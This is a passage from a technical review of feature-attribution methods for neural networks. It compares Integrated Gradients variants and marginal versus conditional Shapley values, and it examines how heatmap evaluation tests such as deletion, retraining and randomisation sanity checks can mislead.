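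| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, pets | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.87 | 0.74 | 7.65 | 15.26 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 0.38 | 4.30 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.86 | 3.46 |

Manifold IG also resisted attacks that try to replace one heatmap with another. On pet images with a ResNet18 classifier, the heatmaps before and after the attack had a similarity of 0.91 for Manifold IG and 0.48 for IG, where 1 means identical. But the attacks targeted IG, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that an attack designed for Manifold IG might succeed. Some of the stability probably comes from the VAE, which removes noise from the image before the explanation begins.

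Individual scores can be unreliable even when the path is realistic. In the thermometer example, the straight path stayed on the data, but the scores could be 11 and −10. Training constrains the total change along a realistic path, but each feature's score depends on its own derivative, which can include a large part that points off the data.

### Guidance in the latent space

Guided IG produces unrealistic inputs for a different reason. It changes a few pixels at a time, while a realistic change usually involves many at once. *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proves that if realistic images form a smooth manifold, a sufficiently small step of this kind generally leaves it. A small step that stays on the manifold can deviate from the tangent space only in proportion to the square of the step size, but changing a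 few pixels generally causes a deviation proportional to the step size itself, which is larger when steps are small.

Their method, MA-GIG, applies Guided IG's rule to latent codes:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph with an existing VAE, and start from the baseline's code.
2. Decode the current code and compute how the class probability changes with each number in the code.
3. Select the numbers with the smallest gradients, for example the lowest 10 per cent, and move them part of the way towards the photograph's code.
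4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
5. Replace the first and last decoded images with the actual baseline and photograph, then add up each pixel's gradient times its change along the sequence.

Changing one number in the code changes many pixels together, in a pattern the decoder learned. Unlike Manifold IG, the method explains the original photograph and does not retrain the classifier.

Kim and colleagues compared the methods by DiffID, where higher is better.

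| Images and network | IG | Manifold IG | Guided IG | IG² | MA-GIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.382 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.608 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.427 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.222 | 0.346 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.082 | 0.313 |
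| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.182 | 0.271 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.304 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.257 | 0.328 |

MA-GIG came first in eight of the nine comparisons. Manifold IG, whose path ignores the classifier, did worse than ordinary IG in eight. A method that follows a straight line between latent codes did worse than IG in all nine. On this measure, following a generative model helped only when combined with Guided IG's rule for avoiding large gradients.

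The evidence that MA-GIG's path is more realistic is also indirect. On 100 ImageNet photographs, MA-GIG's intermediate images were more similar to the final photograph than Guided IG's were, by a standard measure of perceptual similarity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not show how close an image is to the data manifold.

### The second model

The main objection to generated baselines and paths is that the explanation depends on another model, whose mistakes can change the scores. Suppose a classifier outputs $x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ is the evidence from a lesion and $x_2$ represents a hospital's mark in the corner of the scan. Both equal 1 in the scan being explained.

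| Comparison | Score of lesion | Score of mark |
|---|---|---|
| Black image and original scan | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy version without the mark, and original scan | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy version with the mark, and original scan | 1 | 0 |
| Black image and a reconstruction that lost the mark | 1 | 0 |

The classifier is the same in every row, but in the last two the generator hides the classifier's reliance on the mark. The scores in each row add up to the difference between the outputs for the two images compared, so a completeness check finds no error. To detect the lost mark, the user has to compare the sum, which is 1, with the output for the original scan, which is 2. To detect the retained mark, the user has to run the classifier on the "healthy" version, where the output is still 1.

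The two generators of Geiger and colleagues can err in opposite ways. Their diffusion model does not use the classifier, so it can leave in evidence that the classifier relies on. Their VAE search continues until the classifier is confident, which should remove such evidence, but the changes that produce this confidence may have nothing to do with health.

Manifold IG has a further problem because its classifier is trained on reconstructions. If the VAE cannot reproduce the mark, the classifier never learns to use it, and the heatmap explains a different model from one trained on the original scans. MA-GIG avoids this by ending its path at the real photograph. But any detail that the decoder cannot reproduce appears all at once in the last step, so its score depends on the gradient at a single image, which is the weakness IG was meant to remove.

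The choice of generator affects the scores. Kim and colleagues tried four VAEs with ResNet18 on ImageNet and obtained DiffID scores from 0.233 to 0.264, a wider gap than the one between Guided IG and MA-GIG in the table. The VAE that reproduced images most accurately had the lowest score, so a small reconstruction error is not enough to show that a VAE will produce good attributions. They suggest that the VAE's training data should resemble the images to explain, and they warn that attributions can get worse if the decoder suits those images poorly.

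Taking the path from the data rather than from the classifier has one advantage. Salek and Enguehard note that different classifiers trained on the same data can share Manifold IG's path. Two nearly identical classifiers would then receive similar scores if their gradients were similar. Guided IG can reverse the ranking of features between two such classifiers merely because it moves the features in a different order for each.

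*Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) builds its paths from the genotypes of people in the study, so it doesn't need the second model. An earlier approach moves each position to a valid value, but the resulting combination may not occur in anyone in the study. Using only observed genotypes solves that problem, but when a variant is rare, there are few genotypes from which to build a path.

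The gaps between examples are much larger for photographs, and even CIFAR-10 was too sparse for the nearest-neighbour method of Anders and colleagues. Dense data do not guarantee better scores either. On the half-moons, Salek and Enguehard tested a method that follows the shortest chain of data points and ignores the model's gradients. Its purity score was 0.470, slightly below the 0.487 of ordinary IG.

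## Should inputs that never occur count?

Methods that replace a black baseline with a realistic image assume that an explanation should ignore how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. Researchers have debated that assumption most openly for Shapley values. A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all orders of adding features, which requires the model's output when some features are missing. Most models accept only complete inputs, so the method has to fill in values for the missing features.

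Let $S$ be the set of features added so far, $x_S$ their values in the input being explained, $\bar S$ the missing features, and $X$ a random example from the data. There are two common ways to fill the gaps:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

The marginal (or interventional) version fills in the missing features from any example, even one that doesn't fit the features already present. With handwritten digits, this means pasting pixels from one digit into another. The conditional (or observational) version averages only over examples that share the features already present. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

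Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant in recent work, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice unsettled.

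### Two copies of one feature

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which the two versions differ. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 0 in half the data and both 1 in the other half. The model outputs $x_1$ and does not use $x_2$. At the input $(1,1)$, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, which leaves a difference of 1/2 to divide between the two features.

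| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Output with no features | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output with $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Output with $x_2$ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output with both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of $x_1$** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Score of $x_2$** | 0 | 1/4 |

If $x_1$ comes first, it raises the output from 1/2 to 1 and $x_2$ adds nothing, in either version. The versions differ when $x_2$ comes first. The marginal version pairs $x_2 = 1$ with a random $x_1$, so the average output stays at 1/2 until $x_1$ is added, and $x_1$ is credited with the full 1/2. In the conditional version, $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so $x_2$ is credited with the 1/2 and $x_1$ with nothing.

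The marginal calculation uses the output at $(0,1)$, an input that never occurs. The conditional calculation uses only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so it gives the same scores to a model that uses $x_2$ instead of $x_1$, and to every thermometer model $f_K$. Like the marginal calculation, IG and expected gradients give the unused feature zero here. Projecting the gradient onto the data agrees with the conditional calculation.

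Conditional scores can also change when the data changes but the model does not. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example in which the two features sometimes disagree. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, the score of $x_2$ at $(1,1)$ falls from 0.25 to 0.2. If the dataset instead gains a third identical column that the model ignores, all three features score 1/6. The marginal scores stay at 1/2 for $x_1$ and zero for the rest.

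### The case for describing the model

Janzing and colleagues argue from causation, distinguishing a feature of the real world from the number that enters the program. The numbers that enter the program cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. To measure the effect of one number, we set it by hand and let the others vary as usual, which is what the marginal version does. Setting $x_2$ by hand does not change $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect.

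On this view, strange inputs matter because they can occur in deployment. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ come from duplicate sensors and the first one breaks. The input $(0,1)$ now occurs, and the score of zero for $x_2$ correctly indicates that the working sensor cannot make up for the broken one.

Janzing and colleagues also report experiments, but these add little because they use linear models and define the correct score as each feature's weight times its distance from the mean. The marginal version computes exactly this score for a linear model.

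In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) tested the conditional version of Shapley values on data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero scores. They warn that in a fairness review, such scores could convince people that a model uses a feature it ignores.

They also found a practical problem with continuous measurements, since hardly any two patients share an exact value. If no one else shares any value with the patient being explained, fixing a single feature leaves only that patient. Whichever feature is fixed first then gets all the credit, so averaging over orders gives every feature the same score. Counting near matches avoids this, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

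Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional values violate linearity, but their example shows instead that conditional scores depend on which features someone chooses to include. In it, a rare case has $x = 5$ and $y = 5$, while in all others $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2. They compare the scores for the functions $y^2$, $x$ and $y^2 + x$, but leave $x$ off the list of features when they score $y^2$ alone. With both features on the list throughout, $y$ scores 11.25 for $y^2$, 2 for $x$ and 13.25 for the sum, as linearity requires.

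In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues saw this dependence in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from four features. When they added body mass index to the features being explained, it received credit even though the model did not use it, and the importance of the other features fell.

### The case for describing the data

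*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) objects that computing marginal Shapley values means running the model on inputs unlike those it was trained on, where its output may be erratic. *shapr* (2025), which introduces software for conditional Shapley values, likewise argues that the model's outputs at implausible combinations of feature values have little practical relevance.

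To show the harm, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In ordinary points, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In the outliers, which make up 1 per cent of the data, the first five features are noisy readings of the opposite value. A detector classified every point correctly, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as right if those five features had the highest scores. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while conditional values failed far less often.

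Frye and colleagues' detector may have been working properly, although they attribute the marginal version's poor results to uncontrolled behavior away from the data. Splicing a point full of zeros with a point full of ones gives a mixture, which they define as an outlier. The marginal version does badly because it compares the outlier with other outliers. That is a good reason to avoid it for this question, even when the model behaves sensibly on every input.

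The conditional version requires an estimate of what the missing features would be, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values and When to Use Them* (2023) describes as its disadvantage. Frye and colleagues trained a second network to predict the model's output from partial inputs. On a dataset with ten yes-or-no features, the lowest possible error was 0.0436. The second network reached 0.0441, compared with 0.0634 for marginal splicing. On their other three datasets, including the handwritten digits, the lowest possible error is unknown, so nobody can tell how much of the error is avoidable.

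### What different users need

Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. Someone debugging a deployed model usually needs the marginal one, because they are looking for a fault in how the model uses its inputs. But a marginal score averages over many spliced inputs, most of which may look nothing like the failure. When the faulty input is available, running the model on it and on a corrected copy is more informative.

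For recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know what to change, Chen and colleagues also favour the marginal version. They trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked each applicant's features by score, and reset up to ten of them to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. It had to, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal score is exactly the change in log-odds from resetting that feature alone. Real applicants may not be able to change one feature alone, since paying off a loan can change several entries at once, and some features, such as age, they cannot lower at all. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on every feature that cannot change, so that those features score zero.

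An auditor can use marginal scores to check whether a model uses the entry for sex, and conditional scores to check whether sex carries information about the decision. In the small example, let $x_2$ be a person's sex and $x_1$ a job category that matches it perfectly. The marginal score for sex is zero, although everyone of one sex gets an output of 1 and everyone else gets 0. A model that uses sex directly makes the same decisions, but its marginal score for sex is 1/2. The conditional score for sex is 1/4 for both models.

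Frye and colleagues produced this situation with US census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 per cent of people. Its marginal score for sex dropped to zero, while its conditional scores remained similar to the original network's. Any model that uses information correlated with sex will produce a nonzero conditional score for sex, so such a score does not prove unfairness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a wider dispute over such indirect influence, which some researchers want explanations to reveal and others find paradoxical. Without using Shapley values, an auditor can test whether a model uses sex directly by changing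 the entry for sex, and whether its outputs differ between the two groups by comparing their averages.

In scientific discovery, the model is only a means of learning about the world. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values put more of the 40 near the top than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values shared credit among correlated genes. An elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

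If two genes always vary together, these data cannot show which of them affects the drug response, so sharing credit between them does not identify the cause. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that ranking a collinear pair amounts to a coin flip and recommend averaging Shapley values over an ensemble of models.

Another option is to score the pair as one unit. In the small example, the pair scores 1/2 in both versions, so they no longer disagree, but we can't tell which copy the model reads. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) keeps that information by separating the model's part of a score from the part due to dependence between features. A simple version of this is to subtract the marginal scores from the conditional ones, which shows that dependence moves 1/4 from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

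### The impossibility theorem

Even the right version does not tell a user whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that, for a rich enough class of models, no rule for interpreting complete and linear attribution scores can guarantee better answers to that question than guessing.

The proof keeps the model the same near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the score any chosen value. In a one-feature example, the input is 1 and the baseline is 0. Model A outputs $x$. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.1 at $x = 0.9$, then outputs $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so IG gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising the feature slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

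A rule that uses only the score must output "rises" with the same probability $q$ for A and B. It is then correct for A with probability $q$ and for B with probability $1 - q$. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin flip. With more features, linearity allows us to add a separate function for each feature and set every score in the same way.

The theorem requires a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question, so that completeness ties the scores to outputs far from the input. It also requires models flexible enough to bend in one place without changing in another. Linear models cannot do this, which is why the loan test could succeed. The theorem takes the worst case over all models in the class, and ordinary training may rarely produce the worst bends.

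Model B has only one bend, so the objection in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does not apply to it. That objection is that we should expect a linear summary to fail to describe a highly nonlinear model.

The proof covers IG and marginal Shapley values and leaves conditional ones for future work. Using only realistic inputs does not remove the difficulty, because the marginal and conditional versions are identical when there is a single feature. If half the data lie at 0 and half at 1, models A and B both score 1/2, even though the calculation uses only inputs that occur. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete and here gives the correct answers, 1 for A and −1 for B.

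As a remedy, the paper recommends choosing a specific question and querying the model directly. One extra evaluation is enough to tell whether raising $x$ from 1 to 1.05 raises the output. It gives 1.05 for A and 0.95 for B. A question about a whole neighbourhood takes repeated queries, and more of them make the answer more reliable. With several features, the user still has to choose between marginal and conditional queries, but now does so explicitly. For example, a marginal query raises an applicant's income while leaving the debts alone, and a conditional query changes both as they usually change together.

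### What evidence can settle

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Deployment records can show how often real inputs break the correlations in the training data. Retraining a model several times and comparing the outputs on spliced inputs would show whether the model's behavior on those inputs is an accident of one training run. If the outputs vary widely, marginal scores still describe the deployed model but are a poor guide to the next version.

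Asking users which scores they prefer does not settle whether inputs that never occur should count. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws every missing feature separately, which produces even stranger inputs than ordinary marginal sampling.

Whether a feature the model doesn't read deserves credit depends on which question the score is meant to answer. In the two-feature example, the model and the data are completely known, so no further measurement could settle whether $x_2$ should score 0 or 1/4. Sarpong and Commey therefore want studies to report the assumptions behind their scores, including how they fill in missing features.

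## Does a cleaner map mean a truer one?

People who try to correct a heatmap need to know whether the new one describes the model better. Many start by judging how it looks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* lists cleaner maps with less noise among its main results, and Kim and colleagues treat the lack of background noise in sample heatmaps as confirmation that MA-GIG gives more faithful explanations.

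How clean a map looks is a poor guide to whether it is true. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared an edge detector's output with heatmaps for an Inception network and found that several methods produced heatmaps strikingly similar to that output. An edge detector doesn't use the network, so its output can't explain a prediction, but someone who expects the outline of a bird to matter may still find it convincing.

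### Deleting and restoring pixels

Most papers therefore also report scores from deletion and insertion tests. A deletion test replaces pixels with a neutral value, starting with those that have the highest attribution. An insertion test starts from an image of neutral values and restores the pixels in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's output as the pixels change, so lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

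Suppose a model outputs $0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C$ and ignores a fourth pixel, $D$. All four pixels equal 1, and deleting a pixel sets it to 0.

| Test and order of pixels | Start | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 3 pixels | 4 pixels | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, A B C D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Deletion, D C B A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, A B C D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
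| Insertion, D C B A | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |

The correct order does better on both tests. But both tests depend only on the order, so scores of 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 do exactly as well as the correct scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.

The deletion test uses pictures with blacked-out pixels, which a network has never seen, as Sundararajan and colleagues cautioned about their own test. It therefore shares the problem that many repairs are meant to solve. For the two thermometers that always agree, the model $11x_1 - 10x_2$ has IG scores of 11 and −10. Deleting $x_1$ lowers the output from 1 to −10, and deleting $x_2$ raises it to 11, so the test fully supports these scores. But it relies on pairs of readings that never occur, so anyone who distrusts the scores for depending on such inputs has the same reason to distrust the test.

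The neutral value that replaces deleted pixels also affects the score. If a deletion test uses black, deleting a black jet's pixels changes nothing, so a map isn't penalized for leaving the jet unmarked. Any method whose baseline matches the test's neutral value has a similar advantage.

### Training a new network on what is left

The remove-and-retrain test avoids unfamiliar inputs by training a new network on images without their top-ranked pixels. Because this network was trained with those pixels blank, a fall in accuracy means that they held information it could not get from the rest of the image. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* reports that when Hooker and colleagues introduced the test in 2019, the plain gradient and several other methods did no better than random rankings.

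That result is limited evidence about the original network. The test measures which pixels are informative to a new network, and researchers have to assume that the original network used the same ones. Suppose a model uses only the first thermometer, and a map correctly marks $x_1$. After researchers delete $x_1$ from all the data, the new network uses $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. The opposite error is also possible. If a method always marks the top of cat pictures and the bottom of dog pictures, the new network can tell the classes apart from the position of the blank area.

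### Replacing the network with a random one

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a map depends on the trained network at all. They replaced an Inception network's weights with random ones in 17 stages, from the output layer downwards, and compared the heatmaps at each stage. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until training accuracy exceeded 95 per cent. These networks had memorised their training images and could only guess on new ones, so a map that reflects what a network has learned should look different for them than for networks trained on the correct labels.

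Plain gradients changed in both experiments, and so did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, which produces much cleaner maps than the plain gradient. These maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers the researchers randomised.

In the maps from IG and gradient times input, the bird in one photograph remained visible after several stages of randomization. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored signs, but with signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline lasted because both methods multiply a gradient by a pixel's value or by its difference from the baseline. If random weights turned every gradient into 1 or −1, the absolute values of gradient times input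 would reproduce the photograph exactly.

Critics have criticized both the check's images and its measure of similarity. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so maps for a random network and a trained one may both be right to highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map should change. In one, each picture contained an object from one group, such as an espresso, and an object from another, such as a baboon, but only the first object determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the check on these tasks.

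*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) examines the structural similarity index (SSIM), which many of these comparisons use. SSIM includes a term for the covariance between two maps. Two independent maps of pure noise have an expected covariance of zero, so their similarity is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result in this check. Noisy methods therefore have an advantage regardless of how well they describe the model.

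They also show that a correct map should sometimes stay partly the same when the top layers are randomised. If a network's lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either, whether trained or random, so a correct map leaves the lake blank in both cases. In a residual network, connections around each layer preserve even more, and the class logits before and after randomising one layer were clearly correlated.

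When Binder and colleagues covered regions of the image with blurred patches instead, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input or IG. This reverses the ranking from the randomisation check but does not show that guided backpropagation describes the network. A method that only found the outlines of objects could also do well on this test when blurring an object lowers the output.

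Defenders of the check can accept most of this. Adebayo and colleagues proposed it to rule out methods for particular tasks, not to rank them, and Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation must depend on the model. Later work cited by Binder and colleagues found that IG passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions. Failing the check is strong evidence against a method only if the correct map should have changed, and passing proves little because random noise also passes.

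### Testing the gradient itself

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli tested the assumption behind most heatmaps, that pixels with large gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with small ones. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) they rank pixels by the absolute gradient of the predicted class's logit. They then make two versions of the dataset, one that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and one that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, with zeros everywhere else. After training a new network on each version, they compute

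$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

A random ranking gives zero on average. A negative value means the pixels with small gradients carry more usable information about the label than those with large gradients. Comparing two retrained networks improves on ordinary remove-and-retrain because both are trained on images with the same number of blank pixels.

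| Data and network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), small fully connected network | Positive | Positive, and 10 to 30 points higher at $k = 10$ |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST), small fully connected network | About zero for most $k$ | Positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Positive |
| ImageNet in 10 broad classes, ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below 40 | Positive |

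Stronger adversarial training raised the values on all four datasets. The negative results for ordinary networks depend on the architecture. At $k = 20$, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training. In these networks, gradients after ordinary training ranged from worse than a random ranking to slightly better.

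DiffROAR shares the main limitation of remove-and-retrain, since the new networks may use different pixels from the original. To avoid this problem, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a set of images that each contain a digit and an uninformative patch. The digit, a 0 or a 1, appears at random in the top or bottom half. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly, and blacking out the patch almost never changed a prediction. But only the adversarially trained networks had gradients that did not highlight the patch.

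Blacking out the patch rarely changes the label, but the patch may still affect the logit. Occlusion also marked the patch in ordinary networks, so covering it must have changed the output somewhat. IG, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation marked it too.

The paper's explanation is feature leakage, in which gradients highlight places where the digit appears in other images. If the patch is at the top, the network is still sensitive to digit-like strokes there because the digit could have been in that position. When the digit was always at the top, all of these methods left the patch almost blank. Leftover random weights are a less likely cause, because on four image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them.

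### A proof with a changing signal

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage can occur in a simplified dataset. Each example has $d$ blocks of numbers and a label $y$ of 1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half of the blocks, contains the signal $y u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains noise of size less than $1/(10d)$. The network has one hidden layer with infinitely many ReLU units. Earlier work showed that if gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a classifier with the widest possible margin between the classes.

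According to the theorem, one of these widest-margin classifiers has a gradient of the same positive length on every block in the first half and zero on every block in the second half. The gradient leaves out the blocks that never matter, but it does not show which block holds the signal in the current example. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches this classifier, but in an experiment with 10,000 hidden units, ordinary training produced nearly this pattern.

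Suppose each block is a single number, with $d = 10$ and no noise, so each example has a 1 or −1 in one of the first five positions and zeros elsewhere. The sum of the first five numbers classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 in all five positions. This gradient is correct, because raising any of the five numbers raises the output. Gradient times input would mark only the signal here, since the other numbers are zero. Multiplying by the input doesn't help on BlockMNIST, because the patch is not black and so its pixels are not all zero.

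A second model counts only the part of each number beyond 0.35 in size. It also classifies every example correctly, but its gradient is 1 at the signal and zero elsewhere. If an attack lowers all five numbers by 0.35 in an example whose signal is 1, the plain sum drops from 1 to −0.75, which reverses the classification, while the second model's output drops only from 0.65 to 0.30. Networks that Shah and colleagues trained to resist changes of this size had gradients like the second model's.

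So adversarial training can produce a clean gradient because it changes the model. The plain sum depends on all five positions, and a map that left out four of them would not show its weakness to the attack. The plain sum's gradient misleads only someone who wants to know where the signal is in this example.

### Path methods on shared ground

Martino and Tschiatschek ran the largest of the recent comparisons in *FRInGe*, testing eleven methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs and six networks. Their deletion and insertion tests used a blurred copy of the photograph instead of a neutral colour. They also used Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), which compares the share of attribution restored so far with the share of the network's confidence recovered, and subtracts the gap from the insertion curve. In the four-pixel example, the correct attributions have no gap and keep their insertion score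 of 0.70, while the insertion score for attributions of 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 drops to about 0.54.

The table shows results for nine of the methods, averaged over the six networks. Concentration is 0 when a map's scores are spread evenly and approaches 1 when they fall on only a few pixels.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | MAS insertion (higher is better) | Concentration |
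|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG (path from a blurred copy to the photograph) | 0.651 | 0.145 | 0.643 | 0.642 |
| FRInGe | 0.601 | 0.191 | 0.661 | 0.708 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.600 | 0.165 | 0.576 | 0.537 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.562 | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.513 |
| Guided IG | 0.559 | 0.206 | 0.575 | 0.661 |
| Manifold IG | 0.527 | 0.255 | 0.552 | 0.611 |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.546 | 0.622 |
| Expected gradients | 0.518 | 0.227 | 0.526 | 0.547 |
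| IG² | 0.475 | 0.251 | 0.535 | 0.730 |

Sparse, tidy maps did not always score well. IG² produced the most concentrated maps on every network but had the lowest average insertion score in the table. SmoothGrad's maps were among the most diffuse, yet on all six networks it beat Guided IG and Geodesic IG on both insertion and deletion, and FRInGe on deletion. SmoothGrad doesn't use a path, so a method can achieve much of the gain over IG without one.

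On all six networks, Blur IG had the best insertion and deletion scores, and Guided IG beat ordinary IG on insertion, deletion and MAS. Blur IG's lead may come partly from the test, as the paper acknowledges, because both use blurring to remove information. FRInGe had the highest MAS insertion score on five networks. Without the smoothing terms, FRInGe's insertion score on ResNet-18 fell from 0.492 to 0.347, below ordinary IG's 0.415.

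The order of the methods reverses more sharply under infidelity, the squared error in predicting the effect of small changes. On ResNet-18, seven of the eleven methods had an infidelity between 0.057 and 0.063, while Geodesic IG's was 3,810. Its attributions ranked pixels better than IG's did but were far too large to predict the effect of a small change. Deletion and insertion tests cannot detect such an error because they use only the pixel ranking.

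Many of the differences are small. The 95 per cent intervals for insertion are about ±0.015 around each network's average, so FRInGe's 0.581 and SmoothGrad's 0.582 on ResNet-50 are indistinguishable. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. Ordinary IG scored 0.415 on ResNet-18 and 0.647 on Inception-v3, a wider gap than the average difference between IG and Blur IG. Martino and Tschiatschek also tuned FRInGe on some of the test images for a combination of insertion, deletion and infidelity.

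Other comparisons sometimes rank the methods differently. In Kim and colleagues' ImageNet tests, IG² beat IG on insertion for all three networks, but in the *FRInGe* tests it lost to IG on all six. ResNet-18 appears in both studies, so different networks cannot fully explain the reversal. Guided IG beat IG on ImageNet insertion in both studies, but in Kim and colleagues' tests on pets and flowers, it lost on four of the six combinations of network and dataset.

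New methods also tend to do well in the papers that introduce them. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) proposes Reveal-IG and ranks it first or second on every measure for two networks. Studies that don't promote a new method are therefore valuable, but choosing a measure is a problem for them too. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) examines tests that turn a heatmap into a mask by keeping, for example, the top 5 per cent of pixels. It compares several methods on skin images, including four versions of IG, and finds that the cut-off can affect how gradient-based methods rank. LIME, which scores whole patches of the image, kept a consistent rank.

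Attribution methods whose maps differ widely cannot all be right about the same question. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Noise in the map or in the model

Automatic differentiation computes a network's gradient almost exactly, so a speckled gradient map is usually an accurate picture of the slopes at that input. The plain sum of five numbers shows that slopes on apparently irrelevant features can reflect a real weakness. But a steep slope can also have almost no effect beyond a tiny distance, as in the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. Both kinds of slope produce large scores where a viewer sees nothing important, and smoothing removes or weakens both. A clean map is therefore an improvement only if the model does not depend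 on what the cleaning removed.

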